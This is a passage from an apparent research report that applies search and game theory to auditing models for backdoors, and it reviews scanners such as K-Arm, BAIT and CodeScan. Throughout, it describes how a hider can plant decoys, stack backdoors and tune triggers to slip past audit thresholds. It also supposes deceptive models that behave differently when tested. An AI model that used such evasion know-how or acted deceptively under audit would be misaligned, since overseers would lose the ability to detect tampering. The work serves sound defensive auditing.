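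Some searches also reveal which direction to look in next. *Randomized Binary and Tree Search Under Pressure* (Caracci, Dürr and Verschae, 2025) studies the search for a target on a line, where each query shows whether the target lies to the left or right of a chosen point, and there are too few queries for binary search to be certain of finding it. With six positions and two queries, the best plan is to toss a coin to choose the left or right half and search only there, which guarantees a one-half chance of finding the target. Stopping an ordinary binary search after two queries is never part of an optimal plan, because it leaves two positions unresolved that no two-query search can cover together, and the hider can exploit that. An auditor could face the same problem when bisecting a series of saved training checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared.

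### Keeping the draw secret

The guarantee of 0.714 holds if the hider knows the three plans and their probabilities, but not if the hider knows which plan the auditor has drawn. If the draw leaks before the hider commits, the hider can put the backdoor where the drawn plan is weakest, which is the behaviours for the first plan in the table, the inputs for the second and the weights for the third. The chance of detection then averages 0.632, less than the 0.672 that the fixed plan of two, three and five guarantees without secrecy. An auditor who thinks a leak is more likely than not would do better to use that fixed plan than this mixture.

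The auditor's random draw only has to stay secret while the hider can still act on it. Against a data poisoner, the auditor can make the draw after receiving the final weights. An insider who can still alter the model is a greater danger, so the auditor should obtain a fixed copy before making the draw. A deceptive model that reacts to being tested may be able to respond no matter when the auditor makes the draw.

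Norris's *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader* (1962) considers a hider who watches the search and can move between passes. According to Clarkson and Lin, if the hider can move without penalty, it should use the equalising probabilities to choose a new place after every failed pass. The auditor then learns nothing from each failure. In the running example, each pass has a guaranteed chance of only 1/9.5 of finding the backdoor, where 9.5 is the sum of 1/q, and ten passes together have a guaranteed chance of 0.671. A backdoor fixed in a model's weights can't move, so this case is pessimistic for most audits.

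Guarding against an opponent also lowers the detection probability if there is no opponent. If the auditor's original odds are right, the plan of two, four and four has a detection probability of 0.762, the plan of two, three and five has 0.744, and the mixture has 0.714. The plan of two, three and five looks like a reasonable compromise for an auditor who only partly trusts the odds. Compared with the plan of two, four and four, it lowers the detection probability by less than two percentage points if the odds are right, and raises the worst case from 0.590 to 0.672.

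### Publishing the probabilities

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing. In an audit, the hider would see the probability of each plan but not which one the auditor draws. When the game is zero-sum, seeing these probabilities doesn't change its value, because the auditor's mixture already guarantees 0.714 against a hider who knows it.

Commitment can help the auditor when the hider can also choose not to plant a backdoor. Suppose the hider gains one unit if a backdoor survives, loses L units if caught, and gets zero for doing nothing. If the chance of detection is d, planting a backdoor is worthwhile only when 1 − d is greater than dL. Deterring the hider requires an L above 0.40 when the detection probability is 0.714, but above 0.69 when it is 0.590. Here the auditor wants the hider to know the probabilities and to believe that the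 audit will go ahead even if nobody seems likely to plant anything.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, show why such a plan needs a margin. They study fraud in benefit claims, where an agency announces how often it will check each kind of claim. In one example, people entitled to one unit can claim two, with a penalty of four if an audit catches them. If the agency checks exactly a quarter of the larger claims, these people are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In the worst case they all lie, and the agency's payoff is 0.25. Checking slightly more than a quarter makes honesty the better choice for them and raises the agency's payoff to nearly 1.875.

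In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using Stackelberg security games to oversee AI. In these games, a defender with limited resources chooses how often to protect each of several targets, and an attacker who has observed those frequencies chooses one to attack. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals have used such games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues suggest using them to check training data for poisoned feedback, to divide human and AI reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law, and to decide which models to trust with which tasks. The attackers they consider are mainly people and institutions, though an attack can also represent a model's worst-case failure.

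They acknowledge that an attacker would rarely see a full audit policy, but argue that parts of it leak, such as which samples or annotators tend to get a second check. A policy that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against one who knows less. They also want audits to be random, because even a partial leak would let an attacker exploit a fixed pattern.

The proposal is untested, as Kim and colleagues report no experiments and leave test environments to future work. The patrol schedules are evidence that organisations can use randomised plans, but an airport has a known list of terminals, and there is no agreed list of the ways a language model can fail. Kim and colleagues also point out that nobody yet has a good way to estimate the payoffs, or to combine human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests, which make different kinds of error. A backdoor audit would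 face the same difficulty in estimating q for each place.

### More than one backdoor

If a hider plants several backdoors, the auditor's best response depends on the purpose of the audit. Suppose the running example has two backdoors in different places and the auditor uses the ten-pass mixture. The auditor has about a 0.92 chance of finding at least one, whichever two places the hider chooses, but only about a 0.51 chance of finding both. A second backdoor therefore helps an auditor who will reject the model after finding any backdoor, but makes the task harder for one who plans to remove the backdoors found and then use the model.

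Most of the theory concerns searches that continue until every object is found. In the simplest case, each place holds at most one object and a single pass always finds it. Lidbetter solved this game. The hider's best strategy is to choose each set of places with probability proportional to the product of their search times. With three places that take equal time to search, finding one object takes 2 passes on average, and finding two takes 2.67. Whatever the searcher has found so far, the remaining objects are still optimally hidden among the remaining places, so the searcher gains nothing by changing the plan after each discovery.

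In *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2018), the hider can put several objects in the same place. Each pass over a place finds one object if any are left there, but doesn't show whether there are more. If all passes take the same effort, the hider should choose uniformly among all the possible arrangements. With two objects and two places, the hider puts both objects in the first place, both in the second, or one in each, each with probability one third. Finding both objects then takes 2.67 passes on average. The searcher should somewhat favor going back to a place that has just yielded an object, rather than choose purely at random among the places that might still hold one.

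When search costs differ between places, the hider may do better by stacking objects in the expensive one. If passes cost 10 in one place and 1 in the other, the generalised equalising strategy for two objects forces an average cost of 20.0. Always putting one object in the expensive place and randomising only the other raises this to 20.1. The gain is small, but a hider may want to always put some of its backdoors in the place that costs most to search. An auditor who finds one backdoor there should consider looking for another before moving on.

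A hider may need only some of the backdoors to survive. *The solution to an open problem for a caching game* (2015) studies a game in which a searcher has limited resources and a hider needs to keep a minimum amount of hidden material, such as the explosives for an attack. The searcher wins by leaving the hider with less than that minimum. For most backdoors the minimum is one, because a single working trigger is enough to produce the target behaviour. In the two-backdoor example, at least one survives the ten passes about 49% of the time, compared with 29% if the hider plants only one.

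## How decoys and false alarms change the best division

In the running example so far, a pass either finds the backdoor or finds nothing. Real passes also find false leads, like the one from the Jane Street model whose code changed with the year in its instructions. An auditor who doesn't want to report a backdoor in a clean model has to check each lead, which uses the same budget as the search. A hider who knows this can plant decoys to use up the budget.

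### The price of a false lead

Suppose a pass costs t and turns up f false leads on average, each of which takes C to check. The effective cost of the pass is then

t + fC.

If the auditor checks every lead and the checks are reliable, decoys don't change the probability that a pass detects a backdoor. They only reduce the number of passes the budget allows.

The same sum appears in a study of decoys at sea for the US Office of Naval Research. Moore (1972), in *Semi-Markov Models of Search in the Presence of Decoys*, modelled a submarine looking for a valuable ship among decoys that its crew can't tell from the ship without spending time on each one. If the submarine comes across the ship at rate b and decoys at rate d, it meets d/b decoys on average before it meets the ship. When only one vessel is in view at a time, the average search takes

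1/b + (d/b)C,

which is the time an undisturbed search would take plus the expected number of decoys times the cost of checking one.

Moore also worked through cases in which several vessels could be in view at once. In one, where a check took five hours, 20 decoys cut the chance of finding the ship within nine days from 0.6 to 0.2, while a single decoy made almost no difference. The submarine could detect these decoys from 80 nautical miles away, but the ship from only 25. Across Moore's cases, search times rose steeply only when the decoys differed from the ship in speed and detectability. A decoy has to look like the target until someone checks it, but it works best if it is easier to find than the target.

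In the running example, suppose that a quarter of the passes over the inputs turn up a decoy and that checking one takes as much effort as two passes. Each input pass then costs 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 units. Because the number of decoys varies from audit to audit, let the budget of ten units be a limit on average spending. As before, the auditor equalises the chance of a miss, m, across the three places. The average numbers of passes needed are

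weights: 1 + (0.5 − m)/0.25

inputs: 2 + (0.36 − m)/0.144

behaviours: 4 + (0.4096 − m)/0.0819.

The formula for the behaviours now starts from four passes because the auditor can no longer afford more than five. Multiplying the input passes by 1.5 and setting the total cost to ten gives

18.75 − 26.62m = 10,

so m ≈ 0.329. Guaranteed detection falls from about 0.714 to about 0.671. If every plan the auditor might draw had to fit within ten units on its own, some half-units would go unused and the guarantee would be about 0.667.

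The auditor now makes fewer passes over the inputs (2.2 instead of 2.5) but spends more of the budget there (3.3 units instead of 2.5). Keeping the old division of the budget would be a mistake, because the 2.5 units for the inputs would then cover only 1.7 passes, and the auditor would find a backdoor there 56% of the time.

The damage also depends on where the decoys are. The table compares the three places at the same rate of false leads, with each pass adding half a pass of checking.

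| Place with decoys | Passes on weights | Passes on inputs | Passes on behaviours | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 2.51 | 5.63 | 0.714 |
| Weights | 1.72 | 2.28 | 5.13 | 0.681 |
| Inputs | 1.69 | 2.22 | 4.99 | 0.671 |
| Behaviours | 1.49 | 1.93 | 4.39 | 0.622 |

Decoys do the most harm when they are placed among the behaviours, where the auditor already needs the most passes. They also lower detection in places without decoys, so a hider can put decoys in one place and the backdoor in another.

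### Which place to search first

When the auditor knows the odds, false leads change the order of the passes as well as their number. Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2008), in *Optimal discrete search with imperfect specificity*, worked out the new order for a search for a hostage in one of several city blocks. A sensor scans one block at a time, and whenever it raises an alarm, a ground team goes through that block. The team makes no mistakes, and clearing a wrong block takes it a known time C. If f is the chance of an alarm in a block without the hostage, the expected search is shortest when the next scan always goes to the block with the highest

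pq/(t + fC).

With no false alarms, this is Blackwell's rule. The time the team spends in the right block doesn't affect the ranking, because the team spends that time once whatever the order. It can also write out the whole order in advance and skip any block it has cleared.

In the running example, the first pass over the inputs has a 0.2 chance of finding the backdoor, and the first pass over the weights has a 0.1 chance. The inputs still come first when each pass over them effectively uses 1.5 units of budget, including checking. The weights would come first if the checking took more than one extra unit per pass. With ten units and the auditor's original odds, the best plan is now two passes on the weights, four on the inputs and two on the behaviours, which lowers the chance of detection from 0.762 to 0.693. The plan makes room for the checking by cutting only passes on the behaviours,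 which an auditor facing an informed hider couldn't safely do.

The best ranking depends on C, the cost of a check. Kress and colleagues show that when checks are extremely slow or risky, the searcher should rank places by pq/f, which maximises the chance that the first alarm is genuine. That would suit an auditor who can accuse a developer only once. If a separate team does the checking while the search continues, C is effectively zero and false alarms no longer affect the ranking. If all passes also cost the same, this ranking also gives the best chance of detection for any fixed number of passes. Kress and colleagues don't prove this for searchers who pay for checks out of a fixed budget, where one long check could leave too little for the next pass on the list.

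Their search model fits an audit more closely when each place is small enough for a single check to settle, such as one output class of an image classifier. The ground team in the model clears a whole block, but an auditor who rules out one candidate trigger among the inputs has learned almost nothing about the billions of others. The effective cost still applies to a place as large as the inputs, but the auditor has to keep it on the list after a false alarm.

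### Keeping a record of checked leads

Moore assumed that the submarine soon loses track of the decoys it has classified and can waste time on them again. An auditor can avoid this by keeping a log, which saves a lot of time when decoys are conspicuous. Suppose there are 20 decoys, each four times as easy to find as the backdoor. Without a log, the auditor checks 80 false leads on average before reaching the backdoor. With a log, the auditor checks each decoy at most once, and each has a 4/5 chance of turning up before the backdoor, so the average is 16.

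*Some Search Problems with False Contacts* (Dobbie, 1973) analyses a search with such a record. One stationary target lies among real objects that look like it until the searcher inspects them closely, as wrecks and whales can look like a submarine on sonar. The searcher must stop searching to identify each contact, but then marks its position, perhaps with a buoy, and never has to check it again.

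Dobbie (1974) explains in *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts* that the best plan generally depends on how many false targets the searcher has found so far. For example, if an auditor knew that a model had exactly two decoys, the next lead after finding both would have to be real. The searcher can ignore the count if the number of false targets follows a Poisson distribution, which describes objects scattered independently at a known average rate, because finding some of them then reveals nothing about how many are left. Stone and Stanshine's earlier theory of search among false targets had in effect assumed this case. For other distributions, Dobbie found a method only when the number of false targets has an upper limit, and even then the equations were difficult to write down and even more difficult to solve.

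The number of accidental flaws in a model might be close enough to Poisson for the simpler plan to work. The number of planted decoys probably isn't, because a hider chooses how many to plant and may plant them in a batch. An auditor who finds one decoy that looks deliberate can reasonably expect more.

### When there is no time to check

*Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* (Kalbaugh, 1993) studies a searcher who must decide immediately whether each contact is the real target, with known chances of error. The search ends when the searcher decides that a contact is the target, and that decision is final. The false targets are stationary and follow a Poisson distribution, and the aim is to maximise the chance of finding the real target in a fixed time. Kalbaugh derived conditions that any best division of effort must satisfy, and an algorithm that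 finds a division satisfying them when the target's position follows a bell curve and false targets are spread evenly.

Here a false lead can end the search with the wrong answer. Suppose that a quarter of an auditor's passes over the inputs turn up a decoy, and that the auditor mistakes it for a backdoor one time in five. Each pass then has a 5% chance of ending the audit wrongly, and four passes have a chance of about 19% if nothing else ends the audit first. Extra passes over a place full of decoys can therefore make the final answer less reliable. Auditors are rarely under this pressure, since a model's weights don't change while someone checks a lead. But they could be if a release date is hours away, or if the audit contract pays for one report and no follow-up.

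### Accidental decoys in TrojAI's models

Models contain decoys that nobody planted. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it much as they would a backdoor. TrojAI called such flaws natural trojans, though some of its evaluators later preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody had put them there to do harm.

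To find models that might have them, the evaluators took the best detector from each research team and picked out every clean model that at least half of these detectors misjudged. Reese and colleagues report that these models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the twelve rounds examined, and 1% to 3% in the other three. Over all twelve rounds, that is 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%.

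The evaluators then compared these models with random groups of clean models. In some rounds, more of them had been through strong adversarial training than in the random groups. In this training, developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. In one round of language tasks, half of them had been trained on a single dataset of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and the comparison didn't establish that the misjudged models had exploitable flaws. But different teams' detectors often make the same mistake, so an auditor can't safely confirm a lead by running a second detector of the same kind.

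A further experiment tested how closely an accidental flaw can resemble a planted trigger. The evaluators used optimisation to find small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers, some clean and some backdoored, misread a sign. On the backdoored models, many of the most effective patches were rediscovered versions of the planted trigger. Of the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on a class of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After the evaluators excluded rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models looked much alike. No remaining patch of the same form as the planted triggers succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

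A trigger's success rate gives auditors a useful way to sort leads, at least for image classifiers. But TrojAI's evaluators deliberately built triggers that almost always worked. A hider could settle for a trigger that works 70% of the time, so a low success rate justifies checking a lead later but not discarding it.

Accidental flaws can also be much less visible than a patch. The evaluators trained a model that named the type of facility in satellite images with 67% accuracy. Its errors on military facilities differed sharply between images taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. For each feature, the evaluators tried many windows and reported the one with the strongest effect, which exaggerates the effects somewhat. They left for future work whether models with more of these flaws set off more false alarms, which is the question that matters most to an auditor.

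There is less evidence for language models. The final report has a chapter on natural trojans in large language models, but its experiments use planted ones. The evaluators found that trigger words received more attention in backdoored Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models than in clean ones, but they didn't count natural trojans. Language models clearly have accidental decoys, since a search for triggers can return jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training without any backdoor. No one has measured how many such leads a pass would produce in a typical language model, so any value of f for an audit is a guess.

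### When planting decoys pays the hider

Few studies treat false targets as part of a game, as Hohzaki (2007) noted. He analysed a game in which a target moves to avoid a searcher and false contacts interrupt the search. Those contacts come from noise or from objects that happen to resemble the target, so the target doesn't choose them. A hider who can choose decoys has to weigh their cost against the searching they prevent. Moore suggested that future work ask how many decoys a defender with limited funds should build, and of what kind.

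A hider can sometimes add a decoy without extra work. In *The solution to an open problem for a caching game*, the hider can dig only to a total depth of one unit, and the searcher has to find every object to win. In one case, there are two objects and two sites, and the searcher can dig at least one unit but less than one and a half. If the hider always puts both objects at the bottom of a single one-unit hole, the searcher wins half the time by guessing the site. The hider does better by choosing at random among three arrangements. In two of them, one for each site, one object is at the bottom of a one-unit hole and the other is halfway down the same hole. In the third, one object is half a unit deep at each site. A searcher who finds an object half a unit down doesn't know whether to keep digging or switch sites, and can't dig far enough to do both, so wins only a third of the time. The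 halfway object requires no extra digging because the hider has to dig past that depth anyway to bury the other one.

How hard it is to add a decoy to a model depends on the hider. Someone who poisons training data probably needs extra examples for each decoy, and each one increases the chance that someone notices the poisoning. An insider who edits the weights has to add the decoy without disturbing the model's ordinary behaviour. A deceptive model could create decoys with no effort by behaving oddly on a few harmless prompts during the audit.

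The larger drawback of decoys is that they can make the auditor suspicious. In the running example, decoys among the inputs raise the backdoor's chance of surviving the audit from 0.286 to 0.329, but the auditor has about a 47% chance of finding at least one decoy. If finding one leads the auditor to reject the model more than about 28% of the time, the hider would have done better without decoys. Decoys, like a second backdoor, therefore help the hider only if the auditor is unlikely to reject the model on finding one. A hider can reduce the risk by making decoys look like accidental flaws, which is easier the more such flaws models have.

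At least one experiment has tested a deliberately planted decoy. *SGBA* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2021) added a decoy trigger to image classifiers and reported that average detection rates fell from over 90% to under 10%. The attack also disguised the weights, so it is unclear how much of the drop the decoy caused. No published experiment appears to have done the same in a language model. TrojAI's evaluators often trained image classifiers on triggers that had no effect, but they did this to make the real trigger more specific, not to mislead anyone.

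### Replies to decoys

If an auditor ignores the kind of lead that most often turns out to be false, a hider who learns of this can safely hide a backdoor there. For example, ignoring every trigger with a success rate below 80% would reduce guaranteed detection to zero, because the hider could build a trigger that works 70% of the time.

Checking only a random share s of the leads avoids this but is still wasteful. An input pass then finds the backdoor with probability qs and costs t + sfC, so its return per unit of cost is

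qs/(t + sfC) = q/(t/s + fC),

which is highest when s is 1. The auditor has already paid for the pass that produced the lead, and skipping the check throws that effort away. So if leads look alike, it is better to make fewer passes and check everything they turn up.

A quick second test can reduce the work of checking without ignoring anything outright. Suppose the test takes a fifth of a pass, dismisses 80% of decoys and wrongly dismisses 5% of real backdoors. The average work of checking per input pass falls from 0.5 to 0.15 passes, and guaranteed detection rises from 0.671 to 0.693, which recovers about half of the detection lost to decoys. The test stops being worthwhile if it wrongly dismisses more than about 20% of real backdoors. If a hider has studied the test and can get a backdoor past it half the time, guaranteed detection drops to 0.592, well below the 0.671 the auditor would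 get without the test.

The best second tests therefore look for something the hider can't change without weakening the backdoor. Repeating a prompt rules out leads caused by random variation in the model's replies, but not decoys, whose effects are repeatable. K-Arm, a scanner for image classifiers, tests for symmetry, because two classes that naturally look alike are easy to confuse in both directions, while a planted trigger usually works in only one.

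The auditor can also cap the effort spent on any one lead. With a cap of K, decoys can't raise the average effort per pass above t + fK, however elaborate they are. Without a cap, a single decoy that takes ten passes to rule out would use up the whole budget in the example. But a hider who knows the cap can build a backdoor that takes slightly more effort than that to confirm. The auditor can make this harder by choosing the cap at random for each lead, and can report leads that reach the cap as unresolved so that nobody mistakes them for cleared ones.

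Finally, the auditor can treat a planted decoy as evidence of a backdoor. Suppose a model has a 10% prior chance of containing a backdoor, and decoys that look deliberate turn up in 20% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones. Finding one raises the chance of a backdoor to 69%. If they turned up in 7% of clean models, the share that at least half of TrojAI's teams mistook for backdoored, the chance would rise only to 24%. A reference model can help distinguish planted decoys from accidental flaws. A flaw that both models share is probably an accident, or at least older than the tampering the auditor is looking for, while one that appears only in the suspect model needs an explanation.

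## Shifting compute between candidates while a scan runs

So far this report has treated a pass as a single unit of effort that either finds the backdoor or doesn't. But within a pass, a scanner may work through hundreds of candidates, and each one shows some sign of progress long before it is finished. The auditor can run every candidate to the end, drop most of them after a short trial, or keep them all open and move effort to whichever currently looks best. Successive halving drops candidates more gradually. It gives each one a short trial, discards the worse half, doubles the trial length for the rest, and repeats.

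Shifting compute between candidates as results come in is a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", without knowing how well each one pays. Each pull can win money and gives information about the machine, so the gambler has to weigh playing the best machine so far against trying others that might be better. The index rule for known odds sets the order of passes in advance, so it doesn't work well when a scanner reports partial progress.

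The most direct test of this idea on backdoors is several years old and concerns image classifiers. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared all three ways of allocating a scanning budget on models from the TrojAI competition.

### 529 candidates and ten minutes

The scanners in that comparison mostly work backward from a label to a trigger. Neural Cleanse, the standard exhaustive method, takes some clean images and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give all of them a chosen label. A planted trigger tends to produce an unusually small patch because the model has learned to respond to the trigger.

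The auditor doesn't know the target label, so every label is a candidate. Some backdoors work only on images of one class, so every pair of original and target labels is a candidate too. A model with N labels therefore has N + N(N − 1) = N² candidates, which is 529 for 23 labels and a million for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large image collection.

TrojAI's time limits ruled out trying every candidate. Teams had 24 hours to scan 100 models in round 1 and 144 in round 2, or about 14 and 10 minutes per model. Round 3 had 288 models and a 36-hour limit, or seven and a half minutes per model (Kulp-McDowall, 2020, *Round 3 is Now Live!*). Shen and colleagues give the limit for rounds 3 and 4 as 48 hours, so the organisers may have extended it later. Neural Cleanse couldn't finish scanning a single 23-label model in 15 hours.

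### How K-Arm divides the time

K-Arm treats each candidate as an arm of the bandit and works on one at a time, in short turns. In each turn, an optimiser searches for a patch that is smaller than before but still changes the label on more than 99% of the images. It stops after ten sweeps through the images if it hasn't found one.

Every candidate first gets two warm-up turns. K-Arm then scores each one by

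(reduction in patch size ÷ time spent so far) + 100,000 ÷ current patch size.

The size is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The paper prints the first subtraction with its terms reversed, which would penalise progress and contradicts the paper's explanation. Suppose one candidate's patch has shrunk from 2,000 to 1,000 in 20 seconds, and another's from 850 to 800 in the same time. The first scores 150 and the second 127.5, so the first goes next even though its patch is still larger. As progress slows, the second term dominates the score and the candidates with the smallest patches get the compute time.

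K-Arm works on the highest-scoring candidate in 70% of turns and on a randomly chosen one in the other 30%. The scan ends when a patch is small enough or time runs out. K-Arm flags the model if the smallest patch is below 300.

The random picks are meant to give a true target that starts badly another chance, but they rarely reach it when there are many candidates. With 529 candidates, each one is picked at random only about once in 1,760 turns. A neglected target is more likely to be picked again because the leading candidates stop making progress and their scores fall.

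With 529 candidates, the warm-up also uses most of the time, because it takes 1,058 turns before any selection begins. Shen and colleagues therefore added a pre-screen that needs no optimisation, only the model's outputs on clean images the auditor already has. Poisoning tends to raise the target label's score slightly even on clean images, because the model learns to associate that label with ordinary features of the poisoned ones. K-Arm therefore keeps a pair of labels only if the target is in the model's top quarter of labels for at least 90% of clean images from the original class.

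The last addition is a symmetry test to help distinguish natural trojans from planted ones. When K-Arm works on a pair of labels, it also searches for a patch that works in the opposite direction, then divides the forward score by the backward score. A large ratio suggests a planted trigger. In one clean TrojAI model, a small patch turned sign class 4 into the similar-looking class 20, and a patch of about the same size did the reverse. In a backdoored model, a small patch turned class 13 into class 1, but reversing the change was much harder.

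### What the comparison found

The early-selection method in the comparison ran each candidate for about ten steps, then finished only the most promising 20%. The table gives accuracy and average time per model on the public training models from TrojAI rounds 2 to 4.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive (Neural Cleanse) | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
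| Early selection | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,482 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
| K-Arm | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screen | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screen and symmetry test | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

The bandit alone was more accurate than early selection and took about half as long, but it was still too slow for the competition. The pre-screen made it fast enough with almost no loss of accuracy, and the symmetry test then raised accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points.

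These accuracies look better than they are because most of the models tested were clean. Shen and colleagues excluded models with backdoors triggered by colour filters, which some rival scanners couldn't handle, and this reduced the 4,119 training models in rounds 1 to 4 to 3,231. About half of the original models were clean, so clean models made up roughly 64% of those that remained. A scanner that labelled every model clean would have been more accurate than early selection and close to plain K-Arm.

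A fairer measure is the AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Early selection scored between 0.54 and 0.61, plain K-Arm between 0.77 and 0.81, and the full version between 0.89 and 0.91. Shen and colleagues had tuned K-Arm's settings on 40 of the round 2 models, but TrojAI's evaluators also ran it on models that no team had seen. On those models, filter triggers included, it scored 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds and ranked first twice and second twice.

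### Why trying everything was less accurate

Neural Cleanse averaged 57% accuracy over rounds 2 to 4, despite taking about nine hours per model. In round 1, where models had only five labels and an exhaustive scan took about ten minutes, Neural Cleanse reached 72%, compared with 90% for K-Arm.

Shen and colleagues explain that an exhaustive scan also spends a lot of optimisation on clean labels, many of which yield a small patch made of natural features if optimised for long enough. Finishing more candidates therefore raises the risk of a false lead. If each fully optimised clean candidate had a 0.2% chance of producing a patch small enough to look planted, finishing all 529 would give a 65% chance of at least one false lead, while finishing 50 would give about 10%. Plain K-Arm did much better than Neural Cleanse, even though neither had a symmetry test to remove false leads.

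This advantage depends on stopping the scan soon enough. In a backdoored model, the true target usually ends up with most of the compute. Because a clean model has no true target, all the compute goes to clean candidates, and a longer scan is more likely to turn one of them into a false alarm. An auditor who runs a longer scan may therefore also need a stricter threshold.

### When the true target starts badly

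Shen and colleagues tested how reliable early progress is by tracking 100 backdoored models from each round of the competition. After the warm-up, the true target had the smallest patch in only 60–70% of them. In one model, it trailed many other candidates until the fifth turn. With continued exploration, the share rose to about 90%, but the number of turns this took differed between rounds, so no single longer warm-up would have suited every round. In the remaining 10% or so of models, the true target never stood out.

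In the running example, suppose a pre-screen halves the effort needed for each pass over the inputs but permanently discards the real trigger 10% of the time. The chance of finding a backdoor in those inputs after k passes is then 0.9(1 − 0.6^k). Against a hider who knows the plan, guaranteed detection still rises from 0.714 to about 0.749, because the auditor can use the saved effort elsewhere. The screen is worthwhile only if it discards the real trigger less than about 23% of the time. Keeping only the leader after K-Arm's warm-up would discard the real trigger 30–40% of the time, and extra passes wouldn't help because repeating the same cut would lose the same triggers.

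An attacker can also affect how often the pre-screen fails. Shen and colleagues found that training a model against the pre-screen can weaken the screen, but also makes the model less accurate. They left open whether an attacker could also weaken the bandit, for example by planting a trigger that makes slow progress at first.

### Staged scans on language models

Later scanners have mostly narrowed down the candidates in stages instead of using a bandit. In round 10, TrojAI set a limit of ten minutes per model for object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, when existing scanners took about 50 hours. Reese and colleagues describe how ODSCAN met this limit by first optimising a trigger against all the boxes in which the model might detect an object, then, after a few steps, concentrating on the boxes that respond most strongly. ODSCAN was 94% accurate on 594 models,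 compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

Language models have far more candidates. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a scanner from the same group as K-Arm, looks for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of that response, adds it to 20 ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues in the same way whatever the prompt.

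BAIT spends extra effort only where the next word is in doubt. If the model's probabilities are spread over many possible next words, BAIT drops the candidate. If one word clearly leads, BAIT accepts it. In between, it tries the five most likely words and looks one step further. In one model, the hidden response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" only 17%, so a scanner that always took the most likely word would have chosen the wrong one. Looking ahead showed that "have" led to "kidnapped" with 99% probability, while the best continuation of "are" had only 17%.

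BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models and took about 13 minutes per model. Scan time depends heavily on vocabulary size, ranging from under five minutes for Llama 2 models with 32,000 tokens to about 40 minutes for Gemma models with 256,000. But BAIT never returns to a token it has dropped, so it can't recover from a bad early decision.

Such mistakes were common in scans of models that write code. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave BAIT the correct first token for 84 poisoned models, but it still stopped in its first stage without a result for 24 of them. BAIT looks for nearly identical wording, while insecure code can use different file and variable names each time. It also raised false alarms on 19 of 27 clean models, because ordinary code is repetitive too. Yan and colleagues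 stopped every scan after six hours, which they note helped BAIT by cutting off later false alarms. Exhaustive search had the same problem with images.

Their own scanner, CodeScan, also has a fast first stage, but it compares the structure of the code instead of its wording. This takes about 0.003 seconds per token, and only code whose structure keeps recurring goes to a language model, which checks it for a named vulnerability. Scans averaged 3,486 seconds, compared with 10,584 when the language model checked the output for every token. Both versions caught all the poisoned models, while CodeScan raised two false alarms on clean models and the slower version raised three. Dropping candidates early can therefore be safe if the test looks for something the backdoor can't easily hide, though CodeScan's auditor has to know which vulnerabilities to look for.

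Staging can also make it practical to search for longer triggers. The search in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) scores each token on its own as a possible trigger, keeps the best ten, tries adding every token in the vocabulary to each of them, and repeats. Finding the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" takes about 51 times as much work as the first sweep. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that would mean testing about five million candidates instead of all million billion possible three-token triggers. But the first sweep could discard a trigger whose words have no effect separately. Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), avoids sweeping the whole vocabulary by first getting the model to leak some of its poisoned training text and then looking for triggers only in that text.

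### What nobody has tested

Bandit algorithms are common in other work on language models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) cites uses such as choosing which model should answer a question and ordering the steps of a jailbreak. But no published backdoor scanner for language models appears to use a bandit or successive halving, and no study appears to have compared dropping candidates early with returning to them later.

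One obstacle is that a bandit needs a candidate's early progress to predict its final result. An image patch can be shrunk gradually, but text changes a whole token at a time. Shen, Cheng and colleagues ran four methods that searched for the trigger and the response together on one poisoned model. The error fluctuated and settled around 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the true pair gave 0.1. Those readings would have given a bandit little basis for allocating compute.

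Using a bandit to divide effort between the weights, inputs and behaviours would be even harder. K-Arm can rank its candidates because each one produces the same kind of result, a patch with a measurable size. A comparison of weights might produce an unusual token, while a behavioural test might produce a strange reply, and these results have no common scale. The auditor would first have to convert each result into a probability that the model has a backdoor, using scans of models whose backdoors are already known.

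## Searching the inputs for a trigger

Nobody can test every possible trigger, so a search on a limited budget must first narrow the candidates. Microsoft's scanner gets the model to repeat training text that contains the trigger. BAIT searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger, and the look-up in ToxScreen mostly tries single tokens. Each method leaves out some triggers, and someone hiding a backdoor who knows the method can choose one of those.

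### Getting the model to leak its trigger

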